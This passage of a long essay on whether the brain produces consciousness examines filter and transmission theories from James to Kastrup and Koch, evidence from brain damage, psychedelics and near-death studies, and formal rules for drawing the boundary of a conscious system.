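James also claimed that the two theories are "exactly on a par", because nobody can explain how a brain would produce consciousness or how it would transmit it. But nobody has detected consciousness before it reaches a brain, whereas a physicist can measure light before it reaches the glass. The transmission theory adds an unseen source, so Smart's argument from simplicity counts against it. James thought the theory had advantages that made up for this. Consciousness wouldn't have to start afresh in every brain, and the theory could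 explain reports of mediums knowing things they never learned through their senses. He believed some of these reports. Readers who don't believe them have much less reason to prefer his theory.

It is also unclear whether whatever survived death would still be the same person. If the brain is like coloured glass, the colour stands for the traits that distinguish one person from another, and it disappears when the glass breaks. James recognised that people want to keep these traits, but left the problem to later lecturers.

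### From Bergson's coat to Huxley's valve

The French philosopher Henri Bergson saw a looser connection between mind and brain than James did. In *Matter and Memory*, he compared the mind to a coat hanging on a nail. The coat falls if someone pulls out the nail, but nobody can work out the shape of the coat from the shape of the nail. In a 1912 lecture included in *Mind-Energy*, he said that the brain prepares movements and keeps the mind's attention on practical life. He compared someone who could follow every atom in a brain to a spectator who sees the actors' gestures but can't hear the play. He thought many different thoughts would suit the same brain state, so unlike James, he could not accept that experience supervenes on the brain.

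Bergson tested his view on memory, which he considered the best case for his opponents. He argued that brain damage impairs the recall of words without destroying the memories, because a strong emotion can bring back a word that a patient seemed to have lost. He also believed that patients with progressive aphasia, a gradual loss of language, lose proper nouns first, then common nouns, then adjectives and finally verbs, wherever the damage begins. He thought verbs last longest because people can act them out.

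The return of a lost word shows that the memory had survived, but it may have survived in another part of the brain. The claim about the order in which words are lost is wrong as a general rule. In 1993 Antonio Damasio and Daniel Tranel described two patients who had trouble finding nouns but could find verbs, and a third with the opposite problem. The first two had damage in the left temporal lobe and the third in the left frontal lobe, so the kind of word a patient loses depends on where the damage is.

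The novelist Aldous Huxley made Bergson's idea famous in *The Doors of Perception* (1954), a book about taking mescaline. He called the brain a "reducing valve" that lets through only the trickle of consciousness an animal needs to survive. He called the consciousness beyond the valve Mind at Large, and he thought drugs like mescaline open the valve.

Huxley knew the theory before he took mescaline. In a letter of 10 April 1953, more than three weeks before the experience, he wrote that a good working hypothesis about the mind "must follow, to some extent, the Bergsonian model". Peter Sjöstedt-Hughes, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, reproduces the letter in Lovering's *Palgrave Handbook of Philosophy and Psychoactive Drug Use* (2024). The experience may have made the theory vivid to Huxley, but he already had it in mind when he interpreted what he saw.

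Huxley supported his account with a passage by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who wrote that each person is potentially capable of perceiving anything that happens anywhere in the universe. When quoting it, Huxley left out "potentially" and changed "anywhere" to "everywhere". Sjöstedt-Hughes adds that Bergson never held that people could perceive everything, although he did think that nothing a person has experienced is ever lost. *Nested hermeneutics* argues that Huxley's choice of quotation wrongly implies that Broad's and Bergson's conclusions support Mind at Large.

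### Idealists, dualists and panpsychists

Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that this view is attractive because consciousness is the one thing nobody can doubt and because idealists don't have to derive mind from matter. But they do have to explain why a mental world obeys physical laws that are the same for everyone. The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup answers that this mental reality is objective and lawful and exists outside any individual's head. He thinks that each person is a part of one universal mind that has become cut off from the rest, like the separate personalities psychiatrists describe in some patients, and that a brain is what such a part looks like from the outside.

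In Kastrup's idealism, the brain is how a person's mind appears to other people, not really a filter between the person and a source of consciousness. On this view, a scan of a stroke shows a change in the patient's mind as others see it. Kastrup can therefore accept every correlation between brain and experience, but only because his theory predicts the same correlations as everyone else's.

Substance dualists believe that the mind is a non-physical thing that interacts with the body. In 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised the classic objection when she asked René Descartes how a soul that takes up no space could push anything. A modern dualist can reply that causes needn't push, since physicists accept forces that act without contact. Jaegwon Kim asks a harder question. If two souls form the same intention at the same moment and only one arm goes up, what makes one soul the cause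 and not the other? For two billiard balls, their positions would settle the question, but souls have no position. A dualist can say that a basic law ties each soul to one body, but this requires a separate law for every person.

If souls move bodies, some nerve cells should fire without a sufficient physical cause. Bergson answered this problem by arguing that physicists had established the conservation of energy only where no will was at work. He added that the will might need to create very little energy, just as slight pressure on a hair-trigger fires a pistol. An effect that small would be hard to rule out, but nobody has found one.

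Panpsychists think the basic constituents of matter have a very simple form of experience. James discussed an early version under the name "mind-dust" and called it the theory of combination, because the brain would combine many scraps of mind into one. Critics ask how, since putting many small minds together doesn't obviously make a large one. Panpsychism is compatible with the brain-only view, because the matter in the woman's brain may be enough for her experience of the rose even if atoms elsewhere have simple experiences of their own.

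| View | Source of human consciousness | What the brain does | Can the brain-only view be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance dualism | A non-physical mind | Exchanges effects with that mind | No |
| Panpsychism | Simple experience in all matter | Combines it into one mind | Yes |
| Kastrup's idealism | A universal mind | Is the outward appearance of one part of that mind | Only as a claim about correlation |
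| Transmission view | A consciousness beyond the brain | Limits or shapes it | Only as a claim about correlation |

### What Christof Koch has said

In August 2026, news sites reported that Koch, the neuroscientist who lost the bet with Chalmers, had suggested that consciousness might be the fabric of reality. Öz (2026) wrote the original article, *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?*, for ScienceAlert. It was based on a talk Koch gave at a symposium in Porto in April and an unpublished essay he shared with the site, not on a new scientific paper. Wilkins (2026) retold the story in *Wild New Paper Claims Human Brain Doesn't Produce Consciousness*, a headline that calls the essay a paper although the article describes it as unpublished. The journal article that Öz links to dates from 2016 and sets out integrated information theory, not idealism.

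In the essay, Koch writes that "Nothing in science explains how three pounds of matter" can love, hate or dream. He turns to Kastrup's idealism, which Öz describes as a theory that the brain filters or shapes consciousness, although that description fits Huxley's view better. Koch doesn't dispute that injury, anaesthesia and electrical stimulation can change or end awareness. He also describes sitting alone on a beach and feeling the boundary between himself and the world dissolve, which "flipped my view of reality", but he doesn't offer this as scientific evidence. He says the most important task now is to turn such insights into testable hypotheses.

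In Beshara Magazine's *Christof Koch* (September 2026), Koch agreed with the interviewer that he was quite sympathetic to Kastrup's idealism. He compared people to whirlpools in an ocean of consciousness. When a whirlpool dissolves, the water remains, but "Christof will disappear". Asked about the psychedelic drugs he had taken, Koch described two experiences that had changed him. He said he could not deny the reality he had encountered, but also that "I could be deluding myself". His website, *The Passions of Christof Koch*, still gives his professional aim as understanding how the cortex "gives rise to any conscious experience".

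None of this is evidence that consciousness exists outside brains. Koch lost the bet because neuroscientists couldn't agree on which brain activity accompanies conscious experience, and he told Beshara Magazine that the search for that activity doesn't depend on whether a scientist is a physicalist, a dualist or an idealist. The slow progress of that search therefore doesn't favour idealism.

### When damage changes a person

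Defenders of the filter accept that ordinary experience depends heavily on the brain. Marshall, in *The brain doesn't create consciousness*, mentions the blow to the head that knocks out a boxer and the loss of sight after damage to the visual cortex. A broken television also loses its picture, so these cases don't trouble the theory much. But a fault in a television doesn't make the newsreader forget a name or turn a cautious character in a film into a gambler. Changes in the brain do things like that:

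- **Memory.** In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept his intelligence but could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still learned to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and got better from day to day without remembering that he had practised.
- **Judgement.** In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant who lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour operation. He went on scoring far above average on intelligence tests, but he put his savings into a reckless business and went bankrupt.
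- **Character.** In 2005 doctors at the Mayo Clinic reported on 11 patients with Parkinson's disease who had become compulsive gamblers while taking drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine. In eight of them, the gambling stopped after the doctors reduced or withdrew the drug.

The Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, whom James quotes, answered evidence of this kind by saying that an injury may destroy only the mechanism through which consciousness shows itself. Coloured glass is also a better comparison for the brain than a television, because glass alters what comes through it. But if the brain supplies a person's memories, judgement and desires, whatever it transmits adds little except the bare fact of being conscious.

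The reply also has a cost, which a small calculation makes clear. Suppose there are ten patterns of deficit that might follow an operation like Molaison's. One theory says only that the brain is a filter and that damage will change what gets through, so it gives each pattern a probability of 0.1. Another says that the hippocampus forms memories of events. It gives the pattern that actually occurred a probability of 0.8 and divides the other 0.2 among the remaining nine. Bayes' theorem says how far the result should move someone's opinion:

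odds after the result = odds before × (0.8 ÷ 0.1) = odds before × 8

Someone who thought the two theories equally likely should now favour the second by 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. Someone who thought the filter theory ten times as likely should still favour it, but only by 10 to 8. Another independent result with the same numbers would multiply the odds on the second theory by 8 again, to 64 times their original value.

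A filter theorist may say that the hippocampus is the part of the filter that lets new memories through. This version also gives the observed pattern 0.8. But if nothing in the theory favoured it beforehand, there were nine other versions, each suited to a different pattern, and each deserved a tenth of the theory's probability. Together they gave the observed pattern a probability of

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.2 ÷ 9) = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1

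so choosing the right version afterwards doesn't remove the disadvantage.

The example doesn't refute every filter theory, because the bare claim that the brain produces consciousness doesn't predict Molaison's deficit either. The 0.8 comes from a detailed account of what the hippocampus does. A transmission theorist can adopt that account in advance and predict the same deficits. The prediction then doesn't depend on whether the brain produces or transmits consciousness, and the ratio is 1 to 1. To gain support, a filter theory has to predict something its rival doesn't.

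The obvious prediction is that a person sometimes experiences more when the brain does less, but filter theorists disagree about this. James wrote that the barrier is lowest "when the brain is in full activity", so he would expect a busier brain to go with fuller consciousness. Huxley thought that mescaline and illness let more in by inhibiting ordinary brain activity. Theorists who can appeal to either version, whatever brain scans show, haven't committed to a prediction.

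### Less activity under psychedelics

In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues published a result that seemed to favour Huxley. They injected psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, into volunteers in a brain scanner, and measured blood flow in 15 people and blood oxygen levels in another 15. The participants reported profound changes in consciousness, but the scans showed only decreases in blood flow and oxygen levels, which were largest in the thalamus and in highly connected regions along the middle of the brain. People with larger decreases reported stronger effects. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which defends idealism, says that this finding directly challenges the idea that brain metabolism generates consciousness.

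Other studies have found different results. In 1997 Franz Vollenweider and colleagues gave psilocybin by mouth to ten volunteers and found that glucose use rose by about a quarter in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. In 2016 Carhart-Harris's group studied 20 people who had taken LSD. Blood flow to the visual cortex increased, and participants with larger increases reported stronger visual hallucinations.

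In 2017 Michael Schartner and colleagues reported that recordings of the brain's magnetic field were more varied under psilocybin, LSD and ketamine than in ordinary waking. The perturbational complexity index is based on a similar idea, that a conscious brain does many different things at once. In 2024 Joshua Siegel and colleagues scanned seven people repeatedly before, during and after a large dose of psilocybin. The drug disrupted the usual coordination between brain areas more than three times as much as methylphenidate, a stimulant used for comparison.

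A fall in blood flow doesn't mean that all brain activity has fallen. Many neurons inhibit others, so less activity in one area can allow more in another, and psychedelics also affect blood vessels directly. The decreases in 2012 were modest, and the brain remained highly active. A production theorist has to explain why this altered activity accompanies such intense experience, but nothing in the scans suggests that the experience came from outside the brain.

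### Clarity shortly before death

Some people with severe dementia who haven't spoken sensibly for months suddenly recognise their families and talk clearly, then die soon after. The biologist Michael Nahm named this terminal lucidity. In the cases he and his colleagues collected from medical literature, about 43 per cent of the episodes happened on the last day of life and 84 per cent within the last week. These figures leave out people who became lucid and lived on, because writers chose the cases partly for how they ended.

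In 2021 Alexander Batthyány and Bruce Greyson published a larger collection of 124 cases of dementia, gathered from caregivers and other witnesses. In most cases the witnesses described an apparently complete return of memory and speech. People who had seen something remarkable were presumably more likely to respond, so the study can't show how often such recoveries happen. In 2009 the psychiatrist Sandy Macleod reported on 100 consecutive deaths in a hospice and found six patients who had brightened unexpectedly in their last two days. Not all of his patients had dementia, but he did count the deaths in which no such change occurred.

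Memories that return within an hour in a person with dementia may have been in the brain all along, because the disease may block access to memories before it destroys them. A filter theorist can argue that they were never in the brain, since no change in the brain could restore destroyed memories so quickly. But in 2016 Dheeraj Roy and colleagues found that a memory could survive in the brains of mice bred to develop a condition like early Alzheimer's disease, even when the mice could not recall it. The mice had forgotten a place where they had received a shock, but they froze in fear when the researchers used light to activate the brain cells that had been active during the shock.

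Nobody knows what could restore a dying person's access to lost mental abilities, though changes in stress hormones and brain chemistry are possible causes. The studies that collected witnesses' accounts of terminal lucidity did not record brain activity. Terminal lucidity shows that a badly damaged brain can do more than doctors expected, but until researchers record an episode, it doesn't show that the brain was inactive.

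### Surges in dying brains

In 2013 Jimo Borjigin's group at the University of Michigan stopped the hearts of nine anaesthetised rats while recording from their brains. For up to 30 seconds afterwards, before the recordings went flat, fast waves spread across the brain in close coordination. By some measures these waves were stronger than when the rats had been awake.

The group looked for the same thing in people in a 2023 study of recordings from four comatose patients, who died after doctors removed their ventilators with their families' agreement. Fast activity surged in two of the four, partly at the back of the brain, where Siclari found that activity predicts dreaming. Both of those patients had a history of seizures, which might explain the surges. Because none of the patients survived, nobody can say whether they experienced anything.

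Such surges might explain why some people report vivid experiences after their hearts have stopped. They are also a reason not to assume that brain activity stops when the heart does.

Near-death experiences may not require a dying brain. In 2018 Christopher Timmermann and colleagues gave the psychedelic DMT to 13 healthy volunteers, who then filled in a standard questionnaire on these experiences. All 13 scored above the level researchers use to identify a near-death experience. None of them was near death, so a bright light or a feeling of leaving the body doesn't by itself show that a person's brain had stopped.

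### Pictures that only a floating observer could see

Accurate perception while the brain is known to be inactive would be much better evidence. The person must report something they couldn't have guessed or learned in the ordinary way, and someone must be able to establish when they perceived it. A recording must also show no brain activity at that time. Scalp electrodes pick up little from deep structures, so even a flat recording would leave some doubt about the brain stem.

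The case of Pam Reynolds is famous because it seems to meet these conditions. In 1991 surgeons in Arizona cooled her body, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her head to repair a bulging artery. Her brain recordings were flat for part of the operation. Afterwards she described the saw that opened her skull and a remark that the blood vessels in her groin were too small. Both descriptions were broadly accurate. But the sawing and the remark both came about two hours before her heart stopped, when she was under anaesthesia and her brain still had its blood supply. Some patients become aware under anaesthesia. Her defenders answer that clicking earphones should have kept her from hearing anything, but the events would still fall outside the period when her brain recordings were flat.

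Sam Parnia, a doctor who specialises in resuscitation, designed a study called AWARE to remove such uncertainty. His team put up about a thousand shelves in hospitals, each with a picture that only someone looking down from the ceiling could see. The results, published in 2014, covered 2,060 cardiac arrests at 15 hospitals. Of the 330 patients who survived, 101 completed the full interviews, and nine of those had had a near-death experience. Two of the nine also described seeing and hearing their own resuscitation.

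One of the two, a man of 57, correctly described people in the room and a machine that gave spoken instructions. The researchers used the machine's timing to estimate that he had been aware for up to three minutes after his heart stopped. His room had no shelf, and nobody was recording his brain activity. Chest compressions would also have pushed some blood through his brain.

The pictures were unlikely to settle anything, because only 22 per cent of the arrests happened in areas with shelves. If each of the two patients had a 22 per cent chance of being near a shelf, the expected number who could have looked down at a picture was 0.44, and the probability that neither could was 0.78 × 0.78, or about 0.61.

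In AWARE II, which Parnia's team published in 2023, researchers at 25 hospitals brought the equipment to the patient. While doctors tried to restart the heart, a tablet showed a picture, headphones repeated the names of three fruits, and sensors recorded brain activity and oxygen. The study covered 567 cardiac arrests. Of the 53 patients who survived, 28 were well enough to be interviewed. Eleven of them had memories that suggested some awareness, and six of these described something like a near-death experience. Nobody identified the picture. One person named the fruits, but this might have been a lucky guess or ordinary hearing.

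The brain recordings matter more for the debate than the picture. Nearly half of the usable ones showed almost no activity. But in some patients, kinds of brain waves that occur in conscious people came back as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, although the brain was short of oxygen. A patient who remembers being resuscitated may therefore have had a working brain for part of that time. None of the patients who reported memories had a usable recording, so the researchers could not match any memory to a brain state.

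No study has shown accurate perception by someone whose brain was known to be inactive, but these studies were too small to rule it out. Both completed about one interview for every 20 cardiac arrests. In the first, two of 101 people remembered watching or hearing their resuscitation, or roughly one for every thousand arrests. At that rate, researchers would have to set up a picture and a working brain recorder for about 10,000 patients, while their hearts were still stopped, to expect ten such people.

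## Formal rules for drawing the boundary of a conscious system

A larger study of cardiac arrest might reveal whether anyone has experiences while the brain is inactive, but it wouldn't settle which parts of a living person make up an ordinary experience such as seeing a rose. Arguments about that tend to stall because each side relies on the view it already holds to decide whether the heart, the eye or the rose is a cause of the experience or part of it. A general rule would help if both sides could apply it without first agreeing on where experience is.

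There are three main candidate rules for drawing the boundary of a conscious system. Mutual manipulability is a rule for finding the parts of biological mechanisms, and Markov blankets come from statistics. Only the exclusion rule comes from a theory of consciousness, Tononi's integrated information theory.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, based mutual manipulability on the way biologists work. A roundworm backs away when someone taps its head. To find out whether a certain touch neuron belongs to the mechanism, researchers tap the worm and record whether the neuron fires. They also destroy the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, or stimulate it without a tap. Craver, Glennan and Povich restate the rule in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021). A candidate belongs to a mechanism if it meets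 three conditions:

1. The candidate is a part of the whole system.
2. Some change to what the candidate does changes what the whole does.
3. Some change to what the whole does changes what the candidate does.

In 2007 Craver added that a part doesn't belong to a mechanism if changing the part doesn't affect what the whole mechanism does, and changing what the whole does doesn't affect the part. If only one of these changes has an effect, the part's status remains open.

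Mckilliam (2024) applies the rule to consciousness in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle for NCC research* (NCC stands for neural correlate of consciousness). Applying electrical current to the fusiform face area changes how a patient sees faces, and activity there rises when a face becomes visible in binocular rivalry, so the area falls inside the boundary. The picture on the screen doesn't, because it stays the same while the subject's experience switches from face to house.

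The body is harder to exclude. Suppose someone watches a frightening film and rates their fear from 0 to 10. An experimenter first reduces one candidate at a time and notes the fear, then shows a more frightening scene at the same volume and notes each candidate. All the figures are invented:

| Candidate | Fear before and after reducing the candidate | Candidate before and after the more frightening scene |
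|---|---|---|
| Activity in a brain area | 7, then 3 | 20, then 45 spikes a second |
| Heart rate | 7, then 5 | 70, then 95 beats a minute |
| Volume of the soundtrack | 7, then 4 | 60, then 60 decibels |

The heart and the brain area both affect the viewer's fear and are affected by it. The soundtrack doesn't meet the second condition, because greater fear doesn't alter it. But if the viewer uses the remote control to turn the volume down to 45 decibels when the film gets too frightening, the loudspeaker meets both conditions.

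Researchers have found this sort of two-way dependence in many places. *Extended spider cognition* explains how to test whether a spider's web belongs to its cognitive system, and *Beyond the 'second brain'* (2026) argues that gut microbes count as part of some processes involving emotion and bodily feeling. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion in the extended cognition debate* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. Instead of memorising the pattern, they looked back at it before picking up each block and again before placing it. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long. Gillett and colleagues count the eye movements as part of the process. However, the result is about how people do a task, and it doesn't show that eye movements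 are part of the experience of seeing the blocks.

The philosopher Beate Krickel worries that the rule includes too much. People also need their arms to move the blocks, but few would call an arm movement part of thinking. She suggests counting only what matters in every way of testing the ability. Her version excludes arm movements, because people could describe the pattern aloud instead. If the ability is having experiences, her version also excludes eye movements, since people have remembered being conscious while completely paralyzed.

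### Which whole?

Lighting a candle in a closed room uses up oxygen, and removing the oxygen puts out the flame, yet most people regard the oxygen as a background condition, not part of the flame. Mckilliam concludes that mutual influence may not be enough unless the candidate is also required to be part of the whole. That requirement brings back the original dispute, because the heart can qualify if the whole is the organism but is excluded before any experiment if the whole is the brain.

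Gillett and colleagues reply that researchers discover the boundaries of a mechanism as they go and don't have to fix them in advance. This is often true in biology, where people agree on what a mechanism does and can check whether it still works, but nobody can check in the same way whether a brain without a body still has experiences.

Blood flow in the brain is a useful test case because Block uses it as his example of something that experience needs but doesn't consist in. Craver excluded the extra blood flow that accompanies mental tasks, arguing that people could still do the tasks without it. But stopping the flow altogether ends experience within seconds, and a change in experience changes the flow. Since the vessels are also parts of the brain, blood flow seems to meet all three conditions. A brain-only theorist would need a further reason to call it merely an enabling condition.

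### Constituents that turn into causes

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) raise a more technical objection in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. In a well-controlled experiment, the experimenter changes one thing and makes sure that nothing else affects the other. But nobody can change a whole without directly changing its parts. If fear consists partly in activity in a brain area, the film can't make the viewer more afraid without changing that activity, so the experimenter can't raise the fear first and then see how it affects the activity. Critics conclude that the third condition asks for an impossible experiment.

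Craver and colleagues answer by describing the whole as a process, which here starts with the tap and ends with the worm's retreat. A neuron belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two, meaning that the tap affects it and it affects the retreat. They also require the neuron to behave in much the same way whether experimenters tap the worm or manipulate the neuron directly. A current strong enough to kill the neuron, for example, proves nothing about taps, because no tap makes it fire so fast.

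The new version avoids the impossible experiment, but Baumgartner and Casini point out that it counts anything on the causal path as a constituent. That is awkward for a debate about whether the body is a constituent or only a cause. Suppose the process begins with light from the rose and ends when the woman says "red". Her retina, visual cortex and tongue muscles all lie in between, but hardly anyone thinks her tongue is part of her seeing red. If the process instead begins at the optic nerve and ends before speech, her retina and tongue no longer count as constituents. The choice of where the process begins and ends therefore largely determines the boundary that the rule was supposed to find.

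The revised rule also gives no way to show that something is *not* a constituent. A person can lose one kidney without much effect because the other takes over, yet both kidneys belong to the system that regulates the blood. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle in place is necessary for riding, and Craver and his colleagues count it as a component even though pedalling doesn't switch it on.

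The upper brain stem may be like the bracket. It has to work for a person to see anything, but it may do much the same thing whether the person sees red or green. If such steady conditions count as constituents, then Merker's candidate, the brain stem, qualifies, but so do gravity and the oxygen in the air. Baumgartner and Casini note that the natural way to exclude gravity is to count only conditions that are parts of the bicycle. For experience, this again requires knowing whether the relevant whole is the brain or the entire organism.

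Mutual manipulability is still useful inside the head, where both sides agree that the candidates are parts of the system. McKilliam compares the prefrontal cortex with a car's turbocharger. Cars can run without one, but in a car that has one, the engine drives the turbocharger and the turbocharger changes how the engine runs. On this view, the prefrontal cortex may be part of the mechanism of consciousness in people who have an intact one, even if some people remain conscious without it. McKilliam calls the rule a defeasible guide, meaning that other evidence can override it.

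### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket separates the inside of a system from the outside statistically. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the term for networks of variables, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later applied it to living things as part of the free energy principle. Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside, or the reverse. As *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* defines it:

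p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The formula applies the idea of screening off to a boundary, and its vertical line means "given". The paper's examples are a brain, whose blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles, and a bacterium, whose blanket includes the cell membrane.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the woman's eye sends a "red" signal at 100 moments, a rose is present at 80 of them, and her brain is in state N at 90. If the eye is a complete blanket, the rose and N should occur together at 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 of those moments. If they occur together at 78, some other route must connect the garden with her brain. Perhaps she can smell the rose, in which case the blanket must also include her nose. For the eye to be a complete blanket, the rose and N must also be independent of each other at moments when it sends any other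 signal.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses the idea to defend a boundary around the brain. As *Multiscale integration* summarizes his argument, the brain is a model of its surroundings that collects evidence for itself by explaining its sensory signals. It has no direct contact with the causes of those signals and can only infer them. Hohwy concludes that the mind ends where the inference ends, at the sensory and motor edges of the brain.

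Kirchhoff and Kiverstein accept the formula but draw the boundary more widely. A cell has a blanket, and so does the organism containing it. They think a person and a notebook can also form a larger system with its own blanket, if together they keep the person's activity organised over time, and they extend this reasoning to conscious experience. *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a blog post about their book, presents the blanket as a formal version of Chalmers's claim that perception and action mark the edge of the mind. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein think that edge can move outwards, whereas Chalmers uses it to exclude the notebook and the rose from experience.

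Both sides can use the same formula because it allows many boundaries. In a simple chain, the rose affects the eye, the eye affects the thalamus, and the thalamus affects the cortex, with no signals going back. The eye separates the rose from the thalamus and cortex, and the thalamus separates the rose and the eye from the cortex. Both are blankets, so the "inside" could be the cortex alone or the cortex and the thalamus together. Real brains have feedback, which complicates the calculation but still allows more than one boundary.

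Andy Clark makes the same point against Hohwy in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, arguing that in living things the formula picks out neither a unique boundary nor a fixed one. Clark thinks this favours the extended mind, but that experience probably stays in the brain. So someone can accept that Markov blankets move without accepting that experience extends beyond the brain. *Direct input variables* (2026) instead treats the wider boundaries as a problem, and rejects the extended mind to protect the free energy principle.

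### What the modeller puts in

Marco Facchin argues that it is circular to use Markov blankets to decide whether the mind extends. The formula for a Markov blanket contains a term for the inside, so a modeller has to choose which states are inside before looking for the blanket around them. A modeller who starts with neurons will find a blanket close to the brain, while one who starts with a person and a notebook will find it further out.

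Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues make a broader criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Pearl's blankets are features of a scientist's model, like the contour lines on a map, but Friston and his followers often treat them as physical boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues think the success of blankets as modeling tools does not support this physical interpretation. Anyone who treats a blanket as the edge of a mind has to add philosophical assumptions, and the conclusion depends mostly on those. Hohwy's added assumption is that a mind is whatever does the inferring.

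Defenders of Markov blankets have tried to make the choice of boundary less arbitrary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) acknowledges the complaint that many systems seem to have many blankets, and that flames and organisms keep exchanging matter with their surroundings. It offers a method for identifying objects whose boundaries move. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) reports a mathematical proof that essentially every system has a blanket, in the appropriate sense, as the number of its variables grows.

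These results help with the worry that some living things might lack Markov blankets, but they make it harder to use blankets to find the boundary of experience. If a candle flame has a blanket, having one can't be what makes a system conscious, and a method that finds the edge of a flame could find the edge of a brain, a body or a cell just as well. Something else has to determine which of these objects has the experience.

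### Only the most integrated system

Integrated information theory has a rule for drawing the boundary of a conscious system. In *Only what exists can cause* (2022), Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues start from features that they think every experience has. One is that an experience is definite. For example, a person's visual field has a left and a right side but doesn't extend behind the head. They infer that the physical system underlying an experience must also have a definite boundary.

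Integrated information theorists find the boundary of a conscious system by calculating how integrated each candidate system is. Roughly, they calculate how much of a system's power over its own past and future states would be lost if the system were cut in two. The system's integrated information depends on the cut that destroys the least of this power, so adding a part can lower the figure. Suppose cutting the connections between two units destroys 0.8 units of this power. If a third unit has only a faint connection to them, cutting it off might destroy 0.1, so the group of three scores 0.1.

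By the exclusion rule, only the system with the highest score among those that overlap is conscious. Everything outside it is a background condition, however much it influences what happens inside. With invented scores, and supposing that no other overlapping system scores higher:

| | Loosely connected body | Tightly connected body |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Brain plus body | 1.2 | 3.5 |
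| Conscious system | Brain | Brain plus body |

If the brain scores higher than the whole organism, the heart and the glands are only background. If the organism scores higher, it is conscious and the brain has no separate experience of its own. The brain's own score can be the same in both cases, so examining the brain alone can't show which system is conscious. Integrated information theory also holds that the character of an experience depends on the structure of the whole conscious system, so two people with matching brains could have different experiences. Tononi and Koch expect the conscious system to be a set of neurons towards the back of the cortex, but their rule doesn't assume the brain-only view.

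It can also shrink the boundary. If part of the cortex scored 3.2 and the whole brain 3.0, the rest of the brain would be background. The upper brain stem would then have the same status as the heart, the reverse of what Merker believes.

This rule avoids the circularity of the other two, but it lets the boundary shift abruptly. A small change in the connections could raise the score for brain plus body from 2.9 to 3.1. The conscious system would then be the whole organism instead of the brain, though it is hard to imagine what the person would notice.

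The step from experience to the physical system is also open to question. Even if each experience has definite limits, that doesn't rule out two overlapping systems each having its own experience, just as two clubs can share members and still each have a definite membership list.

In practice, nobody can apply the rule to a human being. Even the roundworm's 302 neurons form 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, possible groups, and a full search would have to score every one. Researchers must rely on indirect predictions instead. The theory's defenders expected lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, but the Cogitate experiment did not find it.

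### Two girls and one bridge of tissue

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head and connected by brain tissue. According to Jolij's *A Higher Dimension of Consciousness* (2022), they share parts of the thalamus, and each appears to have access to some of the other's sensations, although they have distinct personalities. Jolij takes this as an example of one sensory experience belonging to two minds, but warns that formal scientific tests are lacking.

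Suppose careful tests confirmed that Krista could name a colour that only Tatiana's eyes could see. Under the mutual manipulability criterion, Tatiana's brain might well count as part of the mechanism of Krista's experience, because changing activity in Tatiana's visual cortex could change what Krista reports, and changing what Krista sees could change activity in Tatiana's brain. But this depends on treating the two girls as one system. If the system is Krista alone, her sister's brain is a source of signals, much like an extra eye.

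Markov blankets don't determine the boundary either. A modeller could draw one around each girl's brain, counting the connecting tissue as a sensory surface, or draw a single blanket around both brains.

The exclusion rule would determine how many conscious systems there are if anyone could calculate the scores. If each brain scored 3.0 and the two together 1.8, there would be two conscious systems. If the pair scored 3.4, there would be one, and neither girl would have experiences of her own. The girls' separate personalities make a single system hard to believe. The rule also conflicts with Jolij's reading of the case. Under the rule, two conscious systems can't overlap, so the same piece of thalamus can't belong to both. At most, one signal could cause a separate experience in each girl, just as two people can see the same rose.

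That simpler explanation would account for the existing reports. Even so, the brain-only view needs careful wording. If Krista's experience did depend constitutively on activity in Tatiana's cortex, its minimal basis would consist entirely of brain tissue, but some of that tissue would be Tatiana's.

### The field around the neurons

In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, a paper mainly about quantum theory, the physicist Adrian Kent (2023) raises another possibility, that experience depends on the fields the brain disturbs, including parts of them that have already left the head. Active neurons disturb the electromagnetic field around them, and moving ions very slightly disturb the gravitational field. In principle, precise enough measurements of these fields might reveal the state of the brain. If so, the fields would match the person's experience as closely as the neurons do.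 Kent concludes that all the evidence linking the mind to the brain is potentially just as consistent with experience depending on the fields. He doesn't claim that it does, but he thinks a theory of consciousness should explain why experience depends on the brain and not on the brain's after-effects.

The thousand trials with the rose couldn't decide the matter, because no trial can separate state N from a field pattern that always occurs with it. The table for brains without bodies has the same gap.

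Mutual manipulability does distinguish the field that stays in the brain's tissue from radiation that has left the head. The field in the tissue can qualify as part of the mechanism because neurons change it and it changes them in return. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues, including Koch, found in slices of rat cortex that weak electric fields could shift the timing of neurons' firing. Radiation that has left the head doesn't qualify because it has no such effect on what the person does next.

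Kent could say that an experience might depend on the departing field even if it changes nothing in the brain. But that view faces the same difficulty as epiphenomenalism. It also oddly implies that the woman's experience would belong to something moving away from her at the speed of light.

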